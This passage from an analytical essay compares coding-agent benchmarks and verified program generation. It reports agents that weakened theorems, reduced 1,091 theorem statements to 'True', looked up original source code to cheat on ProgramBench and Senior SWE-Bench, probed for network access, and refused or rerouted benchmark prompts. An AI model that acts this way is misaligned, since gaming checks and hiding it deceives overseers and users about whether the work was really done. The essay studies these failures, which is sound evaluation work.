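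Specifications that models write can be even emptier. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to HumanEval problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, "verified" meant little more than that the code was well formed and would terminate. The paper gives more prominence to the finding that only 1.9% had a postcondition referring to a definition in the separate specification file. That measure is less informative, because a postcondition can be good without such a reference, as those of `Largest` are.

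Their own system requires the reference. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation, though faulty tests or translation errors could account for some of the failures.

Agents may also change the theorem they are supposed to prove. Rinard reports that when a proof became difficult, his agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion or added assumptions. A reviewer who checks only that the proof compiles won't notice these changes.

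Other faults lie outside the proof. Axon once stored values in a processor register that macOS reserves. An ordinary test caught the mistake, but a proof could easily have missed it because the formal model described the hardware and did not include the macOS rule. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that feeding unusual inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program ran on.

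The proofs are still useful. In Axon, one failed proof revealed that the compiler generated no code for certain assignments between floating-point variables. The error appeared only when one variable was in memory and the other in a register, a combination that tests could easily have missed.

### The largest programs with proofs

Agents have moved well beyond functions of under 100 lines. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) described a proof of about 7,800 lines for one stage of a compiler. Claude Code wrote the proof in about 96 hours under her guidance, using an earlier human proof as a template. De Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (March 2026) reported that ten agents had built a small programming language called Radix, with 52 theorems, in a weekend. Rinard's agent wrote Axon from scratch in 34 days.

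*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest result in which agents produced both a program and its proof, but it is a port of existing software. The agents translated the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean in about six weeks. Google DeepMind's agents wrote more Lean code to verify the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, but the library already existed.

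| Project | What the agents started from | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Radix | New program | About 7,400, including proofs |
| Axon | New program | 38,188, of which about 6,400 are executable code |
| CompCert4Lean | Verified compiler in another language | 396,160, including proofs, comments and blank lines |
| Signal library | Existing compiled program | About 6.5 million, for the specifications and proof |

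The median target in ProgramBench, the benchmark for rebuilding whole programs, has 8,635 lines. CompCert4Lean is about 46 times that size, but much of it is proofs, and the design, specifications and original proofs were available to copy. Axon is a fairer comparison because it was a new program. Its executable code is about three-quarters the size of the ProgramBench median, and some of that code, including the parser, has no proof. The comparison is rough because lines in different languages aren't equivalent, but it suggests that agents can now produce a verified program nearly as large as a typical ProgramBench target, at least in a field as well documented as compilers and with an expert supervising.

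The port had serious errors despite its accurate starting point. The first review of CompCert4Lean found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivially provable. The files had still compiled without errors. Wang and colleagues had scheduled this review before most of the proof work, so the agents could restore the statements first. The expert in charge sent 1,071 messages over the whole project, only three of which gave technical direction, but the recorded usage was 83.5 billion tokens.

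Once a program has a correctness theorem, later changes can be checked against it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean compiler produce faster programs. On a set of small tests, running times fell to 11.7% below those from the original CompCert, and the theorem still held. The same exercise on the Rocq version gave a 2.3% reduction. The gap between the two results is hard to interpret because each version had only one run and some differences were already present at the start.

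Keeping a proof up to date can be slow, though. New features in Axon repeatedly forced changes throughout the compiler and its proofs. The agent wrote the code much faster than it could repair the proofs, and the project was unverified for most of its 34 days.

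## Tests of fixing and extending existing software

Most software has no formal specification, so researchers usually judge a patch by running the project's tests on it. They can score thousands of patches this way, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. This was a serious problem with repair tools built before language models, and it still makes coding agents' scores harder to interpret.

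### GenProg and its patches

GenProg repaired C programs by a method modelled on natural selection. The user gave it a program, at least one test that failed because of the bug, and other tests covering behaviour that the patch should preserve. It then worked in five steps:

1. GenProg recorded which statements each test executed. It concentrated its edits on statements that the failing test reached, especially those that no passing test reached.
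2. It produced a population of variants by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replacing one statement with another.
3. It compiled each variant and scored it by the tests it passed.
4. It combined edits from the higher-scoring variants, mutated the results and scored them again.
5. When a variant passed every test, GenProg removed any edits it didn't need and reported the rest as a patch.

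GenProg never wrote a new statement, so it depended on the plastic surgery hypothesis, the idea that the code needed for a fix often already exists in the program. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) tested it on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs. They reported repairing 55 of them, for about $8 each in rented computing time.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. A plausible patch gives the right output on every test in the suite, while a correct patch fixes the fault without damaging anything else. GenProg had produced plausible patches for only 18 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for two. Many of the other patches had passed because some test scripts checked only the program's exit code, which indicates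 whether it finished normally, and not its output.

Most of the plausible patches just deleted functionality. For example, a patch for the midnight fault in `logsum` might skip every error logged at midnight, and it would pass if the only test for the fault checks that those errors no longer appear under the wrong day. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. The original result of 55 repairs was therefore due more to weak tests than to GenProg's ability to fix bugs.

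### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

SWE-bench also scores patches with tests, but it takes the tests from fixes that people wrote for real projects. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), it contains 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Its builders looked for pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that maintainers had accepted. Each had to resolve an issue and change the project's tests.

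The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the human patch or the new tests. Once it finishes, the benchmark applies its patch and runs two sets of tests, which Epoch AI describes:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the human fix and passed after it. For the midnight fault, one of these would feed `logsum` an error logged at exactly midnight and check the day.
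- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed both before and after the fix. They would check that `logsum` still counts errors at other times correctly.

The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

In the original evaluation in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, a harness that let a model move through files and run commands, raised the figure to about 12.5%, and that the best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

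The last two figures are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset with fewer defective tasks. To create it, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500 (*RealSWE*, 2026). Some of the rise therefore comes from the change of test set, but that can hardly explain an increase from 2% to over 70%. By June 2026, scores on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks were nearly 100%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

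### What the audits found

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a useful measure of leading models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, it reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that could reject a correct solution. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for functionality that the issue didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, although the issue has no instruction to write a function with that name.

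About 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. An agent that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, so a score close to 100% is a little suspicious. A model can sometimes guess the implementation that a test expects, but a model that saw the original fix during training has an advantage. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks.

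SWE-bench Pro was the natural replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial repositories and generally take more work than those in Verified. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too and again reported broken tasks.

### Scores on the newer tests

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, does not use published fixes. Its developers wrote all 113 tasks and their solutions themselves, for 91 open-source projects in five languages, and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Epoch AI notes that the agents have no internet access and that hand-written checks test behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Every model uses the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the whole set four times.

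Most of the tasks seem to involve adding features. In one, the agent must extend array and string slicing in ABS, a small programming language, to accept a step as well as a start and an end. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the prompts are brief and that solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Pro.

When the DeepSWE benchmark appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of it, 16 points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 58%. In October, TecnoAndroid's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash batte GPT 5.6 e Opus 5* reported 77% for an updated version of a small DeepSeek model, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The seven-point rise over GPT-5.5 isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the newer score is for version 1.1 of the benchmark and TecnoAndroid doesn't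 name who measured it.

Two companies have built tests from private code, which models are much less likely to have seen. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* uses 65 changes the company's engineers had already made, nearly all of them in a codebase of 43 million lines. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks, such as calculating taxes and moving customers between systems, from codebases it licensed from other companies.

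A third test, described in Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), starts from 26,314 real sessions with coding agents. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities picked out requests that had gone badly, for example because the user had to rephrase them or undo the agent's edits by hand. They turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria.

| Test and date | Model and harness | Score | What counts as success |
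|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 70% | One attempt passes |
| Real-SWE, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 38.8% | One attempt resolves the task |
| Snowflake, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Snowflake's own agent | 62 of 65 tasks | At least one of three attempts passes |
| Alibaba, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | The result meets every criterion for the task |

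These scores vary so much mainly because the tests have different requirements. Snowflake's figure allows three attempts, while the Alibaba tasks were deliberately drawn from failures, so they are a poor sample of ordinary requests.

The Alibaba test also requires a model to meet about 8.5 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average and completed 26.4% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with a probability of 69.9%, it would have completed about 5% of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of them. Somebody would still have to finish or correct nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

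Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so it gives a rough estimate, and both company tests come from firms with products to sell. Newer models may also do better. The scores above don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which appear in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking from late November.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Maintainers may reject a working patch that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, because they have to maintain the code after the issue is closed.

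METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the reviewers which patches came from AI.

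The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

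Some rejected patches were plausible but incorrect in Qi and colleagues' sense, because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. However, METR told reviewers not to penalise missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents than a real one. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

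METR also had maintainers review rejected patches, ones that had failed the automated tests, for 27 issues. They would have merged a rejected patch in only one case. This result and OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions can both be true, because the two checks used different standards. A patch can resolve the issue but fail an unreasonable test, and still be too untidy for a maintainer to merge.

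Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, scores both whether code works and whether it is also well written. A "basic" solve passes tests of behaviour, and a "tasteful" solve must also meet requirements on code quality, including avoiding bloat and following the project's existing practices. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, at high effort, had a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate of 34.7%, or about 59 and 33 of the 95 tasks. Its output cost an average of $1.80 per task.

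Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tasteful rate, but often succeeded on different tasks. Of the 55 tasks that at least one of them solved tastefully, all three did so on only 13.

Changing the criterion can also reverse a ranking. Under an earlier version of the scoring, reported in Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 led on basic solves, with 56.8% to Claude Fable 5's 46.5%, but trailed on tasteful solves, with 15.9% to Claude Fable 5's 29.1%.

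Other language models judge the quality. A panel of two gave scores about 4% lower than a single judge had. Snorkel says its judges agree well with expert human reviewers, but this is its own assessment. METR's human reviewers provide better evidence that the problem is real, and Senior SWE-Bench suggests that it persisted in models released in mid-2026.

Senior SWE-Bench also had trouble with models that recognised the test. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of this in 49% of a sample of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one trial, Fable 5 recognised the task as a change already made to Immich, a photo application, and checked whether it had network access to look up the real code. Snorkel then limited internet access to an approved list of sites and excluded tasks on which an agent had successfully cheated.

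In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review redundant. He proposes that independent agents review most changes and that people handle only those that are high-risk or that the agents are unsure about. He is probably right that human review can't keep up with the volume of generated code. But the paper presents no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench scores above 80%. METR's results show why such scores are weak evidence that maintainers can stop reading the patches. Poorly written code may also cause little trouble until someone has to extend it, and a test of a single patch can't detect this problem. SlopCodeBench tests for it by having agents build on their own earlier work.

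### Whether additions are harder than fixes

*FeatureBench* (2026) reports one of the largest gaps between fixing bugs and adding features. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench but only 11.0% on FeatureBench. FeatureBench creates each task by removing at least 100 lines of a feature's code from a working project, so that at least ten tests fail. The agent has to write the missing code so that the tests pass again.

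Benchmarks that contain both kinds of work suggest the opposite. Senior SWE-Bench has design-and-build tasks, which are open-ended feature additions, as well as tasks in which the agent investigates and fixes a fault. These were the tasteful solve rates in early July 2026:

| Model | Design-and-build tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
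| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 15.9% |

The right-hand column includes the design-and-build tasks, so all four models must have done worse on the remaining tasks. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because an agent that adapts its checks to each solution helps grade the open-ended tasks.

APEX-SWE, from the company Mercor, has integration tasks, which involve building and connecting systems, and observability tasks, which involve diagnosing and debugging them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 61.3% of the integration tasks and 69.7% of the observability tasks. Every other model did better on integration. Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 47% of the integration tasks and 44% of the observability tasks, if the two categories count equally towards its overall score. These differences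 between the categories are small compared with the margin of error, which is about six points even for the overall scores. The building tasks can't have been much harder than the debugging tasks for either model.

Patch size could explain much of the FeatureBench result. The human patches in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines on average, while every FeatureBench task involves at least 100. Suppose an agent gets each block of 17 lines right with probability 0.744, its success rate on SWE-bench. A change of 100 lines contains about 5.9 such blocks, so the agent would succeed 0.744⁵·⁹, or about 17%, of the time. At 127 lines the figure falls to 11%, the rate Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on FeatureBench. Like the general argument about compounding errors, this calculation ignores repairs, so it doesn't show that length caused the whole drop. But a gap this large could arise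 even if new code were no harder to write, line for line, than a fix.

Most FeatureBench tasks give the agent the names and arguments of the missing functions, while SWE-bench Verified supplies only the issue. These hints ought to make FeatureBench's tasks easier, so they don't explain its low scores. Hints could make other comparisons misleading, though. An agent that receives a function's signature and a description of its behaviour no longer has to decide where the feature's boundaries lie, which is one thing that can make adding a feature difficult.

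Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from two bug-fixing benchmarks and three feature benchmarks, including FeatureBench. Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches were typically larger than the human ones on FeatBench, which gives no implementation hints, and about the same size on FEA-Bench, which supplies signatures and descriptions. The hints may have narrowed the agent's choices, but the projects and tasks also differed. The study cannot isolate the effect of hints because it did not run the same tasks with and without them.

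In its analysis of 14,922 runs by six combinations of model and harness, successful runs tended to involve changes concentrated in fewer parts of a project, in code with fewer connections to other modules and less recent activity. This was true for both Claude and Qwen models.

Runs succeeded more often when the human patch almost entirely added or almost entirely removed code than when it mixed the two. If adding code were the main difficulty, failures should have become steadily more common as the share of added lines rose. However, more than half of the tasks came from one feature benchmark, so some of this pattern may reflect how its builders chose tasks.

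Other tests also suggest that agents do worse when a change is spread more widely. At Snowflake, agents passed 80% of trials on changes confined to Java but 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++. In the Alibaba test, GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of local edits and 17.9% of edits across a repository, although the local tasks, unlike the others, used images, audio or other media as instructions.

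DeepSWE shows that agents can make fairly large additions without detailed design instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on it in May 2026, which makes it hard to argue that current agents can't add features, though GPT-5.5 is also newer than the model in the FeatureBench comparison. None of these studies holds both patch size and hints constant for the same model. They do suggest that agents have more trouble as a change gets longer and involves more of the existing program, whether it fixes a fault or adds a feature. A new feature in its own module can therefore be easier than a fix that changes five existing modules.

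## Tests of rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Rebuilding an existing program leaves the design to the agent but lets it check the required behaviour against the original. Two benchmarks of this task appeared in spring 2026, with results that seemed to contradict each other. In April, METR announced early results from one, Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), under the subtitle "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". In May, Yang and colleagues reported that none of nine models had fully resolved any of the 200 tasks in the other, ProgramBench.

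### How ProgramBench works

The 200 programs come from public GitHub projects, mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code and include the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and the video tool FFmpeg. The median project is nearly eight years old and has 22 contributors. An agent has six hours to reproduce what such a team built, although it doesn't have to repeat the team's false starts.

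The agent receives the compiled program, its documentation, and any files that it couldn't reasonably make for itself, such as sample images. It can run the program but not read it, so it can't use decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like source code. The agent must also write a script that builds its version.

Yang and colleagues blocked the internet because agents used it to cheat. In a separate experiment, they gave four models open internet access and told them cheating was not allowed. A panel of nine language-model judges still flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are rough. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the benchmark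 even while offline.

A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 248,853 hidden tests. It could read each program's source code, and it kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier ones had missed. Software then flagged weak tests, including those that checked only a program's exit code, a weakness that had also inflated GenProg's results. This check cut the average share of tests that a trivial dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests the dummy still passed. On twelve projects whose developers had written their own tests of outward behaviour, the generated tests ran an average of 62% of the code, compared with 66% for the developers' tests.

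Some tests may have been unfair because the test writer could see the source code and the agent being tested couldn't. Suppose `logsum` has an undocumented rule that ignores any machine named `test01`. The test writer could read the rule and test for it, but the agent would find it only by happening to try that name. Yang and colleagues answer that the agent can discover any expected output by running the same command on the original program. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used an option missing from the documentation.

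The audit shows that the agent could have known about every option, but not that it had any reason to try every input. Yang and colleagues also argue that the tasks must be solvable because the original programs pass all the tests, but an original program will always reproduce its own odd behaviour. A few obscure tests could stop an otherwise good rebuild from fully resolving a task.

### ProgramBench scores

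At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved six programs, or 3% of the tasks. Six of the nine models had no almost-resolved tasks. Tasks that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. The models scored higher on small command-line tools, such as the file manager nnn and the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

Within a week, GPT-5.5 had fully resolved one task. These are some of the scores that Yang and colleagues listed on 11 May 2026, all with the harness mini-SWE-agent:

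| Model and reasoning setting | Fully resolved | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5, default | 0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0% | 3.0% |

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts, increased the number of programs it almost resolved from three to 27. The launch results used each company's default settings, so they probably understated what the models could do. *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved the same task at two reasoning settings, in C at one and in Python at the other.

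Later scores are harder to interpret. In September 2026 AnotherWrapper, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.6% on ProgramBench without stating what the percentage measured. If it is the share of tests passed, the model could still have fully resolved very few tasks, because a model that passed exactly 87.6% of the tests on every task would neither resolve nor almost resolve any of them. Mercor runs a separate leaderboard with 100 of these tasks, on which the highest score is 4.3%. A single run would resolve a whole number of the 100 tasks, so this score is presumably an average over several runs.

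DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the previous Fable model, Claude Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, it did one or the other 100% of the time. A ProgramBench score listed for Fable 5 may therefore reflect Opus 4.8's ability more than Fable 5's. The May scores are clearly defined but too old to show what the newest models can do.

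### The effect of requiring every test to pass

ProgramBench's main measure gives no credit for a rebuild that fails one test out of hundreds. If a rebuild fails each of n tests independently with probability q, its chance of passing them all is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

ProgramBench's smallest suite has 224 tests, its median suite has 770 and its largest has 14,645. The chances of a perfect result on each are as follows:

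| Failure rate per test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 93% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 46% | Under 0.0001% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.04% | Effectively zero |

On a task with 770 tests, a rebuild that gets 99.9% of cases right has a 46% chance of passing them all. One that gets 99% right would do so about once in 2,300 tries, though it would almost certainly count as "almost resolved". Scores that count only perfect results can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise very quickly. A model could reduce its failure rate from 5% to 1% and still fully resolve almost nothing, until a further reduction to 0.1% raised its chance to nearly half.

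Real tests aren't independent, so a perfect result is more likely than the formula implies. One mistake in how `logsum` reads dates might cause 50 failures. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect result is 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%, instead of 0.04%. Real suites probably lie between these two cases.

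Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule by noting that every task includes very easy tests, such as whether the program prints a help message. These tests raise the average pass rate even for a poor rebuild. They also reject a 99% threshold because it would allow more than 100 failures on the largest suites. Their argument is strongest for programs where a rare error does serious harm, such as a compression tool that corrupts one file in a thousand. It is weaker for `logsum`, since a version that misaligns one column under a rarely used option is still good.

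The rule also means that the gap between ProgramBench's zero and the scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that writing new programs is much harder than patching. ProgramBench tests a different kind of work, but it also requires much more to be right before it gives any credit, and the score doesn't show how much each difference matters. If an agent that resolves 80% of issues had to resolve 50 independent issues in one project to get any credit, it would succeed about once in 70,000 tries.

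### How the rebuilt code differed from the originals

Yang and colleagues compared the agents' code with the originals only where a rebuild passed at least 75% of its tests. This left 207 runs on 88 tasks, mostly for smaller programs. The rebuilds had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. The rebuild was shorter in 85% of these runs. The agents usually put all their code in a single file or a few files side by side.

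The agents also wrote far fewer functions, and made each one longer:

| Model | Functions in original | Functions in rebuild | Lines per function, original | Lines per function, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The originals differ from row to row because each model reached the 75% mark on a different set of programs.

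Shorter code isn't necessarily worse. Some of these rebuilds failed up to a quarter of the tests, so they are probably shorter partly because they lack some functionality. Agents also chose Python in 36% of all runs, more often than any other language, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust for the same job. The originals may also contain code for old operating systems and rare errors, which the tests never run. Even so, an agent may have found a simpler design than the one a team reached over eight years.

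The small number of files and functions is more worrying, because it suggests that the agents hardly divided the programs into parts. Changing how `logsum` reads dates, for example, is safer if one short function does all the date reading. The hidden tests can't detect how a program is divided, because they check only what it does.

The run records help explain the structure. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never modified an existing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, modifying files 18 times per run on average, and its largest edit typically supplied 44% of the final code. Sonnet 4.6 also scored better than GPT 5.4, which fits the idea that building a program requires revision. But extra work didn't guarantee a better program, since Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 with about a fifth as many calls and a seventh of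 the cost.

### MirrorCode and the gotree rebuild

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full version of MirrorCode on 26 June. The benchmark has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent has the same access to the original program and its documentation as in ProgramBench, but it has no internet access.

The main difference is that a MirrorCode agent can see many of the tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of them. The agent can also run its code against the visible tests without ending the session. A rebuild passes a test only if its output and error messages match the original's exactly, so a `logsum` that printed one extra space would fail. To solve a task, the rebuild must pass every test, including the hidden ones.

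Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a rebuild that calls the original will fail. Epoch AI told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded with the current setup.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours, so by that estimate Opus 4.7 was about six to 49 times as fast. An engineer who already knew the field might need much closer to two weeks.

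The rebuild passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case of a command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI describes the task as solved in its main text but explains in a note that, strictly speaking, it isn't. Under ProgramBench's rules, the same result would count only as almost resolved. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who reads "solved" in one report and "0% resolved" in another might easily overestimate the gap in ability.

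The result is impressive even with the failed test. The calculation that fits FeatureBench's low scores assumes no repairs, and under it even a 1,000-line program would have less than one chance in ten million of containing no mistakes. The agent that rebuilt gotree must have either found and corrected its mistakes or made far fewer than the calculation assumes. Having a thousand or more tests to run as it worked would help it find and correct them.

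On one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, in a single run that cost $2,600. Epoch AI doesn't call it a success, so the run shows only that an agent can keep working for that long. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model failed on the most complex tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch with 56%.

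That percentage can't be compared with just any other MirrorCode score, because Epoch AI uses two sets of rules:

| | Original paper | Current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the rebuild | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
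| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Dropping the small programs should lower a model's score, and the larger budget should raise it. Requiring Ada probably makes the tasks harder, because there is much less published code in Ada than in Go. The leaderboard's time limit would also have stopped the 19-day run just over a third of the way through. Each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks, and its score is the share of attempts that pass every test. Epoch AI says that no model has fully solved the benchmark.

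### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode but fully resolved no tasks on ProgramBench with its default settings. Both benchmarks require every test to pass, so the formal pass criterion can't explain the gap. Looser language made the contrast sharper for gotree, but it can't account for a 56-point gap.

Visible tests are a more likely explanation. An agent in MirrorCode can see examples of the inputs that matter and find out which ones its code gets wrong, while an agent in ProgramBench has to guess which of a program's many possible inputs will matter. Suppose a program has 2,000 independent tests and the agent's code has a 0.1% chance of failing each one. If all the tests are hidden, the chance of a perfect result is about 14%. If the agent can see 66% of the tests and fixes every failure among them, only the other 680 could still fail, and the chance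 of a perfect result rises to about 51%. The real benefit could be larger, because fixing a visible failure will often fix hidden ones with the same cause.

Visible tests can also mislead an agent. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests for programs such as a JSON parser, a database and a C compiler. On average, the gap grew by 23 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, but size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, so the trend is a poor guide to any one program. It still suggests that an agent can pass the visible tests without having built the whole program, especially when the program is large. MirrorCode uses hidden tests, so its scores can't come from fitting the visible tests alone.

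The amount of work per task also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, while the gotree rebuild cost about 66 times as much. ProgramBench's time and step limits seem to explain little of this gap, because Yang and colleagues found that agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was a partial exception, running out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks.

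Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. That seems right, but an agent with no visible tests may stop because it wrongly believes its program is finished. A larger budget won't help it unless something prompts it to continue, such as a failing test or an instruction to keep checking. GPT-5.5's score jumped at higher reasoning settings, which also suggests that many default runs ended too early or involved too little thought.

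The choice of programs probably also mattered. Very large programs such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, which no model came close to rebuilding, lower ProgramBench's average. But half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, while gotree has about 16,000. If size were the main obstacle, Opus 4.7 should have fully resolved at least a few of the smaller ones. Obscure hidden tests may have prevented this. MirrorCode may also have benefited from a more careful choice of tasks, since there were only 25 programs to check.

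Familiarity with the original programs could have raised scores on both benchmarks, since all the ProgramBench programs and most of the MirrorCode ones are public. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making agents use a different language, and Epoch AI tested for it by screening for memorised programs.

These differences all occurred together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each one contributed. A useful experiment would be to run one model on the same programs with the same budget, both with and without visible tests. Without that experiment, the most plausible reading is that models in spring 2026 could rebuild fairly large command-line programs when they had good feedback and plenty of time, but rarely noticed everything that was missing when they had to check their own work.

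### What the original program supplies

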